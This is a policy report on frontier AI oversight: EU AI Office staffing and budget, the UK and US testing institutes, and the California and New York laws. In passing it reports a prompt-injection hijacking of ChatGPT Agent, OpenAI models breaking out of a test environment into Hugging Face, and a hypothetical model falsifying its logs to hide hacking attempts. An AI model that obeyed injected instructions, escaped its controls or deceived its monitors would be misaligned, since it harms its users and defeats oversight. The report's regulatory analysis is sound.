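Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. In 2025 Transformer found that recent AI Office job notices offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with very low tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. But technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year, and the Commission's fixed pay scales leave little room to negotiate. The UK AI Security Institute can pay more than normal civil service rates.

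The contracts are also short. A contract agent starts with one year, which the European Commission can extend to a maximum of six. In *Make a difference*, a July 2026 notice for a legal officer, the Commission also requires a nine-month probation, which could take up most of the first contract. Even six years may be short for enforcement work, since the Commission's case against X under the Digital Services Act took two years from opening to fine. Someone who joined in 2024 would have to leave by 2030 unless they found another type of post.

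Permanent posts are more secure but take more effort to get. In autumn 2026 the EU held a competition for experienced AI and cybersecurity specialists at AD8, a mid-career grade. According to the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *ICT selectieprocedure (AD8) voor AI en cybersecurity experts bij de EU* (2026), candidates took verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning tests, a multiple-choice test on their subject, and a writing test. A good machine-learning engineer could reasonably question whether the abstract reasoning test is relevant to a job testing AI models.

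Candidates for the Office must be EU citizens and know two official EU languages. This excludes most British, American, Indian and Chinese researchers. The UK institute can hire people of almost any nationality for many of its technical jobs.

The Commission also wants a balance of nationalities among its own staff. András Baneth, a consultant on EU careers, told Transformer that this was probably an unspoken political wish rather than a fixed rule. The 2026 notice for a legal officer supports this, as it encourages applications from 14 under-represented countries, including Germany, Poland and Sweden, but reserves no posts for them. Hiring could still be slower if managers hold out for a candidate from a particular country.

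Siddhi Pal of the think tank interface says a more basic problem is that there are few European AI experts. Many move to the United States, and those who stay in Europe often prefer cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels.

Hiring is also slow. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring* gave 27 March 2024 as the deadline for the Office's first call for technology specialists. That recruitment was still under way more than eight months later, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). Under the July 2026 call, applicants fill in a form for the Office and register separately in an EU-wide database. They may then have to sit tests and attend an interview, and passing the tests does not guarantee a job. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates had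 taken other jobs while they waited.

The Office has still hired some people whom an AI company or testing institute would want, including Jan Brauner, from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. But at least two members of staff left the Office for the UK institute in 2025. In August of that year, the institute had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical.

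### The budget

Transformer also published a comparison from the think tank CFG in 2025. It listed funding of €46.5 million for the AI Office and £100 million for the UK institute, which was more than twice as much at the exchange rate of the time. The £100 million was the institute's starting budget, so the comparison is a poor guide to annual spending. It may also leave out the salaries of the Office's permanent officials.

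The Commission does not appear to have published a more recent total, perhaps because the Office has no separate budget. The next important decisions are on the EU's budget for 2027 and its seven-year budget for 2028–2034, and the July 2026 job call depends on both.

### How many people would be enough?

Voss proposed in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units have more than 200 staff between them by the end of 2025. He based the number on the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, which Virkkunen had promised would reach 200 by the same date, and on the UK institute, which already had more than 150 staff although it had no law to enforce.

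The Digital Services Act team is the more useful comparison because it belongs to the same department as the AI Office and also investigates some of the world's largest technology companies. However, the figure of 200 staff was a target, and it is unclear whether the Commission met it. Christoph writes that the team had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience with EU competition cases. The UK institute is a weaker guide because it does a lot of research that the Office could use without repeating.

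Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030, but does not explain how Pour Demain arrived at the number. AI Founders reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts made the same demand in an open letter. Supervising general-purpose AI takes lawyers from the compliance unit as well as the staff of the safety unit. The two units have roughly 60 people by estimate, so they would need to grow by a factor of about 2.7 to reach 160. The article compares 160 with only the 36 people in the safety unit, which gives a factor of 4.4. The 40 contract agents planned for 2027 would bring the estimated total for the two units to about 100.

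Neither proposal is based on a published estimate of the work. A simple calculation suggests that the critics are right that the office needs more staff, though it doesn't show how many. If 30 models passed the upper compute threshold, a safety unit of 40 people would have 1.3 per model. Those people also develop tests, prepare requests for information and respond to alerts. Dividing them among the five types of risk in the Commission's 2025 tender would give teams of eight. Eight would be a respectable number of biosecurity specialists, but one serious investigation could occupy most of them for months.

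More staff would not remove every delay. More engineers could test more models, but a draft fine would still need the Legal Service's opinion and the commissioners' approval. In autumn 2026, Voss criticised the Commission's working methods as unsuited to such a fast-changing technology, according to POLITICO reporting cited by Uuk.

### What can outsiders do?

The Commission can argue that the Office has access to more expertise than its headcount suggests. The Office can call on the 60 members of the Scientific Panel and on contractors such as FAR.AI. The Commission's Joint Research Centre also includes the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a group of scientists who study algorithms. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports DG CNECT and its cybersecurity unit, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model, Agence Europe reports. The Omnibus also requires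 the EU to give the Office adequate resources, but it sets no amount.

Some of this help is limited. The Scientific Panel held only its second regular meeting, and its first in person, on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Its members can advise on how to test a model, but they cannot follow a case every day. ENISA's support goes partly to a cybersecurity unit outside the AI Office, so the Office may have to compete for ENISA's time.

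How much the Office can hand over depends on the task. The tasks below are based on the Commission's July 2026 job call and the Office's duties under the Act, but the judgements about how much of each it can hand over are inferences.

| Task | Can outsiders do it? | What the Office must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Building benchmarks | Yes | Specify the work and check its quality |
| Testing a model | Yes, if the Commission appoints them | Choose the questions and defend the results |
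| Following new technology and risks | Mostly | Decide which developments call for action |
| Reading safety frameworks and incident reports | Partly | Protect company secrets and respond quickly |
| Questioning a company | Only as technical advisers | Decide what to ask and notice what is missing |
| Opening a case and drafting findings | No | Take responsibility for the legal and technical judgement |

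To investigate the Hugging Face breach, for example, a contractor could rebuild the test environment and check whether OpenAI's current models still try to escape from it. But an official has to decide which internal records to request, recognise an evasive answer, and work out which duty the company may have broken. If the case reached court, the Commission could not defend its decision by saying it had trusted its contractor.

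One clear advantage of contracts over hiring is that the Commission can use people it could not employ. A contractor's staff do not all have to be EU citizens, and the contractor can pay them more than the EU's salary scales allow. A contract is probably better than a permanent post for a rare skill that the Office needs for only a few weeks a year, such as assessing a particular type of chemical weapon.

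Contracting does not create more experts, though. Christoph notes that even fewer people are qualified to evaluate frontier models independently than work in the safety unit, and AI companies want to hire many of them. The Office also needs staff who could run the tests themselves, because without them it may not notice that a contractor used the wrong version of a model or gave up too early.

The six-year limit on these staff may do more harm than their pay. They learn how each company tests its models and where its reports tend to be vague, knowledge that no contractor can quickly replace. The Commission could offer some of them temporary-agent contracts, which it already uses for highly specialised tasks, or help them compete for permanent posts well before their contracts end.

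## What can the British and American testing institutes do without enforcement powers?

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart can test models, tell companies about weaknesses and advise their governments. Neither can demand access to a model, delay its release or fine its developer. Companies have given both bodies access that ordinary customers never get, but they can withdraw it. In autumn 2026 the British institute lost early access to new American models for 17 days.

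### The two bodies in late 2026

The American body, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation earlier in 2026, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards.

| | British institute | American centre |
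|---|---|---|
| Parent | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its website | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Created by | Ministers | Commerce Department |
| Yearly budget | Roughly $80 million | $10 million |
| Leadership | Two directors | An acting director |
| Can demand access to a model? | No | No |

The British institute may have a new parent department. The government has reorganised its departments, which now include a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, has published several of the recent announcements about the institute.

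ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British figure. The British institute may soon have more money. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, the latest Budget provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement did not give the institute's share.

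In October, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, put the British institute's technical staff at "over a hundred" (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). The technical staff has probably grown only slightly since 2025, but it is more than twice the size of the AI Office's whole safety unit. The American centre does not appear to publish a staff number. ABC News calls the centre "tiny" and reports that people have been leaving. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

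Both governments set up these bodies without passing a law to define their powers, so access to unreleased models depends on agreements. In August 2024 the American body signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The UK government has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, none of them legally binding.

If a company refuses to let the institutes test a model before its release, neither can take the company to court. Their evaluators can still test the model after its release, as any customer could, but by then any dangerous ability is already available to the public, and the company's filters may hide what the model can do.

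A developer's refusal to cooperate is less of a problem with open-weight models, which anyone can download. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026. The centre did not need Z.ai's permission to test it. Agreements with developers therefore matter most for the closed American models, which are also the most capable.

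### How the remits changed without legislation

The British institute began as a taskforce, for which the government announced £100 million in April 2023. The taskforce was to help Britain build and adopt foundation models (roughly what the AI Act calls general-purpose models) and make them safe. In November 2023 the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The founding paper gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced AI, doing safety research and sharing information. Helping Britain build and adopt AI was no longer part of its job. The government also said in the paper that the institute was not a regulator.

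In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Weapons and cyberattacks remained priorities, and the government widened the remit by adding a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office. It also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which narrowed the remit, since the founding paper had included AI's effects on society.

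The British institute kept its name in 2026 and took on more work. The Prime Minister's Office wants it to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and is offering its expertise to other countries. The institute is also working out with the National Cyber Security Centre how Britain should respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

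The American body also dates from November 2023, when the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute just after President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the institute survived.

On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft press release left the US institute's responsibilities largely the same. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk reported that Lutnick complained people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations".

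The work changed less than this language suggested. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the body as paying more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still testing for safety and vulnerabilities. FedScoop wrote that its primary role looked "more or less the same".

However, many of the centre's published tasks now concern competition between countries. It has to evaluate the AI systems of America's adversaries, look for backdoors in them, and assess the state of international AI competition. It also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This could make it an awkward partner for the EU's AI Office, since American officials might well see the AI Act as that kind of regulation.

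The second renaming followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* explains. The renaming seems to have barely changed the centre's tasks. The first task on the 2025 list, which SSTI reproduced, differs from today's only in using the old term and mentioning NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

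A more important change in 2026 concerned who directs the staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the planned move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

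Governments can change institutes like these quickly. The EU needed eight months and a new regulation to give its AI Office more systems to supervise, while the British government needed only a press release to drop bias from its institute's focus. The disadvantage is that a minister can remove a subject, or a president can change who sees the results first, without a vote in the legislature.

### One evaluation from access to repair

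In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse websites and carry out tasks for a user on a computer that OpenAI hosted. The company had given the American centre early access, which helped its staff understand how the system worked, and they continued testing it after the release.

The evaluators found two security flaws, but at first thought OpenAI's other protections would stop an attacker from using them. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website the user had logged in to.

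The centre reported the flaws to OpenAI, which fixed them within one business day, according to the company's account that September. If the EU's AI Office had found the same flaws, it could have contacted OpenAI informally, but a binding decision would have taken much longer.

The example is limited evidence, because OpenAI had good reason to cooperate. The flaws endangered its customers, and fixing them was cheap. If the evaluators had concluded that the model was too dangerous to release, OpenAI would have had to choose between ignoring their advice and losing months of sales.

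### How findings reach people with power

A company is usually the first to hear about a problem with its model, and often the only one able to fix it. The institutes also share their findings with others who have different powers.

The British institute can warn ministers directly. On 29 November 2026 its two directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they were "highly uncertain" about this (De Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

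The next day, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and proposed four international "guardrails" covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. He credited conversations with AI companies and other leaders as well as the letter, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

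The institute also has a more personal connection to the Prime Minister's advisers. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. She could presumably raise a worrying result there without first going through a department.

The British institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which can warn organisations about new methods of attack. The American centre coordinates its evaluations with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. NIST assigns it only unclassified evaluations of national security risks, so some of the most sensitive testing must happen elsewhere.

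Sector regulators have legal powers, but not usually over AI developers. If either institute found that a model was good at breaking into hospital networks, a health regulator could probably do little more than make hospitals improve their defences.

The institutes can put pressure on a company by publishing a bad result, especially one whose customers are banks or governments. The American centre had stopped publishing its safety reports by August 2026, when members of Congress began asking why. Without these reports, outsiders cannot tell whether the centre found a problem or whether the company fixed it.

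ABC News also describes a disagreement about the centre's closer relationship with the White House. Critics worry that political staff could soften findings to please the industry, while others think the relationship could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, because a finding might reach the President sooner but be less likely to reach anyone else.

### Do companies share more with a body that cannot punish them?

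One argument is that the institutes get better access to companies because they have no enforcement powers. A company that shows a regulator a weakness may be giving it evidence for a fine. If the company shows the same weakness to a testing institute, it gets free advice from specialists, so its engineers can speak more openly and let evaluators in earlier.

In 2025 OpenAI gave the British institute extensive access. It shared prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, a version of a model that did not refuse requests, and the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

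This is good evidence that an institute can get deep access without legal powers, but weaker evidence that it gets the access because it lacks them. Companies may instead cooperate because the evaluators are skilled, or because they want good relations with the government or hope to avoid regulation. A better test would compare what one company gives the British institute and the EU's AI Office about the same model, but neither body publishes enough to make this possible.

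Voluntary openness already appears to have limits. After the security incidents of summer 2026, the AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests. A company may discuss a flaw it can fix in a day more openly than an incident that could lead to lawsuits.

Companies can also limit what others learn from voluntary testing. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had sound reasons, such as security, but MPs had no way to check.

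### When access stops

Events in September 2026 provide the clearest evidence against relying on goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a Politico report that the White House had asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies finished their own reviews. The Telegraph reported that access resumed after 17 days. On 12 October the Cabinet Office confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

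A foreign government intervened, and the companies had no legal duty to the UK that would have given them a reason to refuse. They do not appear to have fallen out with the institute, so the problem is harder to solve by improving relations with them. The institute could do everything well and still lose access because of a dispute between governments.

AI companies now release major models only weeks apart, so a seventeen-day pause, though short for most regulators, could easily cover the institute's whole normal period for testing a model before release. Evaluators would then have to report on a product that people were already using.

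A British law might not have prevented the interruption. If a White House request had conflicted with a British legal duty, companies might have followed the request and delayed their UK launch. But the duty would have made the request harder to follow, and British ministers could have relied on the law rather than goodwill.

American testing has a similar weakness at home. In August 2026 the Trump administration settled the details of voluntary tests of how well the most advanced models can hack (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The official who announced this did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results. Weeks later, the White House had still not published the framework (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a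 company has refused a test, or passed an easy one, if they do not know what the company agreed to.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should have evidence about powerful AI that it can verify, instead of having to rely entirely on trust in institutions. Voluntary testing can provide such evidence, but only if the company agrees to the test and someone publishes the result.

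### Will Britain give its institute legal backing?

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. More than two years later, the UK still has no law on frontier AI safety, as MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026).

The committee calls the institute's work invaluable but says voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. It identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework. The table compares five of them with the EU's powers over general-purpose models.

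| Gap in the UK | What the EU has |
|---|---|
| Power to demand access to a model | Yes |
| Independent checks of companies' safety claims | The Commission can test a model or appoint experts to do so, but does not have to |
| Controls on models still inside the company | Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies |
| Mandatory incident reports | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| Power to restrict or halt a model's release | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but its power over unreleased ones is uncertain |

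EU law fills several of these gaps, though the EU has barely used the powers it provides. Britain's institute, by contrast, has years of testing experience but no enforcement powers.

In his October speech, Narayan praised Britain's first factory inspectors, four men appointed in 1833 after earlier laws had failed because nobody could enforce them. He then praised the institute's experts. Unlike the inspectors, who could enter a mill and enforce the law there, the institute's experts need an invitation.

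The minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but the government does not appear to have announced a bill on frontier models. Its closest plan is to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers data centres and essential services such as health, energy and water. The Cabinet Office is considering how the bill and related rules could deal with serious AI incidents, near misses and AI systems that evade human control. As announced, the bill would require organisations to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours.

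Incident reports would help the institute learn what goes wrong after a model is in use, but they would not give it early access to models. A hospital that reported an attack might also know very little about the model behind it. AI developers have the most useful information, but they would have no new duty to share it unless the government extends the bill to them.

Burnham's proposed guardrails go further. He told MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and could perhaps work inside their laboratories. Hungary has suggested something similar for the EU. For now, Burnham is pursuing his guardrails through an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to reach during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

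The committee notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside the UK's jurisdiction. British law cannot solve this problem alone, and an international agreement would help. Parliament could require these companies to let the institute test a model before they sell it in Britain, but a company could respond by launching elsewhere first. The law could leave fines to a separate regulator, so that the institute's evaluators kept some of their present relationship with the companies. Engineers might speak less freely if they thought their answers would reach that regulator, so Parliament would have to decide how much the institute could pass on.

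## Who enforces frontier AI law in the United States?

State governments enforce frontier AI law, and they divide the work between several offices. In California, an emergency agency receives reports of serious incidents, and the Attorney General takes companies to court. New York has put a new AI office inside its financial regulator, which will share the work with the state's Attorney General from 1 January 2027. Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier models, so federal agencies can use only older, more general laws against developers. President Trump's administration is trying to override the states.

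### California's Senate Bill 53

California first considered creating a dedicated regulator. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an early version of a bill on frontier models, would have set up a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. The division would have reviewed yearly reports from developers, published summaries of its findings and charged fees. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final bill and asked a group of experts to propose a different framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

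The law that followed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), gives the work to existing offices instead. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company counts as a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model.

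"Catastrophic risk" covers only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

Three offices share the work:

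- The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, which developers must send within 15 days of discovering an incident. It also receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally.
- The Attorney General can sue large developers for up to $1 million per violation. No other body can seek these penalties.
- The Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommends changes to the legislature.

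A late amendment to the California bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis from the state legislature. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the lower maximum is 0.2 percent of that revenue. The EU can fine a company 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

The Department of Technology's job could be the most important of the three, because better training methods may let companies build very capable models with less than 10^26 operations. The law would not count these as frontier models. The department can recommend a lower threshold, but the legislature would have to pass another law to adopt it. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law.

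### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul thought the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's thresholds and most of its definitions.

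The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have let the Attorney General read companies' unredacted safety plans. Under the amended version, a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives companies' reports instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Putting this office in a financial regulator makes some sense. The department already enforces cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers, which have 72 hours to report a serious attack, the same deadline AI developers will have for critical safety incidents. It therefore knows how to handle confidential reports from large companies, although that doesn't qualify it to judge a test of whether a model could help make a virus.

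The new office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). It hired its first full-time employee in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Its deputy director, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at an AI security company.

DIGIT has more power to make rules than California's Office of Emergency Services. It can write rules to implement the Act and may add reporting duties, such as requiring more information after an incident. Under SB 53, the Californian office can make rules only to accept a federal reporting scheme as a substitute for its own.

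Large developers will pay for DIGIT's work in "pro rata shares". This gives the office a source of money outside the general state budget, but one that depends on a small number of companies. The Act does not define how to calculate the shares, so the department will have to decide, for instance, whether to charge companies equally or by size.

Large developers must also register with DIGIT before they develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York. They must name their main owners and three contact people, and renew the registration at least every two years. After a hearing, DIGIT can itself fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to register or to correct false information. A full year of fines would total $365,000, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

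New York's Attorney General can sue over more serious violations. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead the unit and that hiring has begun. The unit will also investigate other potential harms from AI and help develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

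| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Reports on models used internally | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule DIGIT agrees to |
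| Can add reporting duties | The legislature | DIGIT or the legislature |
| Seeks penalties in court | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Charge on developers | None | Large developers pay DIGIT's costs |

### One incident in both states

Suppose a large developer uses an unreleased model to write its own software. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, engineers discover that the model has falsified its activity logs to hide repeated attempts to break into an electricity company's network.

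This would probably be a "critical safety incident" under both states' laws, because the model deceived its developer to avoid monitoring, did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and arguably made a catastrophe much more likely. The company had not released the model, but both laws also cover models in internal use. Lawyers still dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers them.

The company would have to report the incident to DIGIT by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, and to California's Office of Emergency Services by 16 March. If the attack could soon cut off power to a hospital, the company would have to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March. Neither law specifies which authority, so the company would have to choose one.

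Both offices must then review the report, but neither law lets them search the company's premises or test the model. DIGIT could question the contact person named in the company's registration, and might by then have written a rule requiring a follow-up report. The Californian office could forward the report to the Attorney General, the Governor, the legislature or the federal government. DIGIT could send it to any government body it chose, and would have to consider sending it to New York's Attorney General.

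The two attorneys general could use their offices' general subpoena powers to investigate further. They might also hear from people inside the company. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing such risks if they report a serious danger to California's Attorney General, and Spangler notes that James's office has a portal for whistleblowers in the technology industry.

Neither Attorney General could seek a penalty under these laws for the attempted break-in itself. They can sue a large developer only for these violations:

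- failing to publish or submit a required document
- making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its framework
- failing to report an incident
- failing to follow its own framework

If the company had followed its framework and reported on time, it would owe nothing under either law. Other laws might still apply, and the electricity company could sue for any damage.

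Now suppose the company sent both reports on 10 March and falsely claimed in public that its monitoring had worked as planned. New York's report would be late, California's would be on time, and the false statement would violate both states' laws. California's Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for the statement. New York's could seek up to $4 million if a court treated the late report as a first violation and the statement as a later one. The $5 million total would be 1 percent of revenue for the smallest "large" developer and 0.01 percent for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

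A smaller frontier developer would have to report the same incident, but both laws penalise only large developers. A smaller developer that did not report it would therefore risk little under these laws, even if its model were just as dangerous.

Some worrying incidents do not have to be reported. California's SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The breach apparently injured nobody, and it is unlikely to have caused $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would therefore have had to report it in California only if the models had deceived the company to get around its controls and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI knows those facts best and would have been the first to judge whether it had to report. Legislators chose this narrow approach. According to the Californian bill analysis, a late amendment limited some categories of incident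 to those that cause actual harm.

### Who tests the model?

The California and New York laws assign people to read reports and take companies to court, but they do not require any state body to check whether a model can do what its developer claims it cannot. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators and disclose how far they were involved in its assessments, but it can comply by disclosing that they were not involved.

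The federal government's testing centre could do some of this work, but developers take part voluntarily and neither state law gives the centre a role. DIGIT's power to add duties covers reporting and publication, so DIGIT probably could not make a company give evaluators access to its model.

The lack of a tester would cause problems in court. A company's framework might say that it will add stronger protections once a model can give expert help with a biological weapon. If the company decided that its latest model could not give such help, an Attorney General who disagreed would have to hire specialists to gather evidence. At first, they could test only the version available to customers. They might get better access through a subpoena or during the lawsuit, but by then the model could have been on the market for a year.

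The laws also rely heavily on what companies promise in their frameworks. An Attorney General can enforce precise limits, but it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague promise. This may encourage companies to write less specific frameworks. New York's law is slightly stricter because it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, and DIGIT could try to explain in its rules what that means.

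### What dividing the work gains and loses

Using existing offices saved time. California did not have to find a director, a building and several dozen specialists before its law took effect, and its Attorney General already had experienced litigators. Because two states have similar laws, one Attorney General can still bring a case if the other loses interest in a company or settles too easily.

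Both states exempt incident reports from public records laws, which should make companies more candid. But the offices that receive the reports can pass them to the attorneys general, so a cautious company will probably still have lawyers review each report closely.

The main disadvantage is that no single office sees all the information. An emergency agency in California might receive a report about a model's deceptive behaviour while DIGIT in New York reads a risk assessment that predicted it. New York can share reports with other governments, but SB 53 permits California to share them only with the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". It is unclear whether that includes other states' agencies.

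Keshav Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would make use of DIGIT's position in the Department of Financial Services. But sharing reports would not help much if none of the recipients had the technical staff to understand them.

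The division also leaves no one with clear power to stop a dangerous model. Neither state law includes a power like the European Commission's to restrict or withdraw a model, so an Attorney General who wanted to halt a release would have to win a court order under another law.

It is too early to judge the results. New York cannot enforce the main duties until January 2027. In California, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of the incidents each year from 2027, which should be the first official account of them. The Attorney General must start publishing a similar summary of whistleblower reports. New York's first summary is due in 2028.

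### What federal agencies can do now

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. If a developer published a safety framework and secretly ignored it, the FTC could treat this as deception. SB 53 forces companies to make public promises, so there are more promises the FTC could act on if companies break them.

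The FTC can demand documents and testimony, but it generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice under its main law. It first has to get an order against the company, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Its power over "unfair" practices covers only those that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, so it is better suited to a chatbot that harms its users than to a model that might one day help a terrorist.

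The Justice Department can prosecute hacking and other crimes, so a person who used a model to attack a power station could go to prison. It would be much harder to prosecute the developer of an AI agent that broke into a computer on its own, because the main federal hacking law requires intent.

The Justice Department also has a specific role in challenging state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. According to Spangler, the order announced an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy. Just over a week later, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026).

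### Can Washington override the states?

Congress can override state laws (known as preemption), but the president cannot do so by executive order alone. The Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a state law on the grounds, for example, that it conflicts with a federal statute or unconstitutionally burdens trade between states. The first argument is difficult without a federal statute on frontier models. California's lawyers could answer the second by pointing out that companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily, which makes the burden look smaller.

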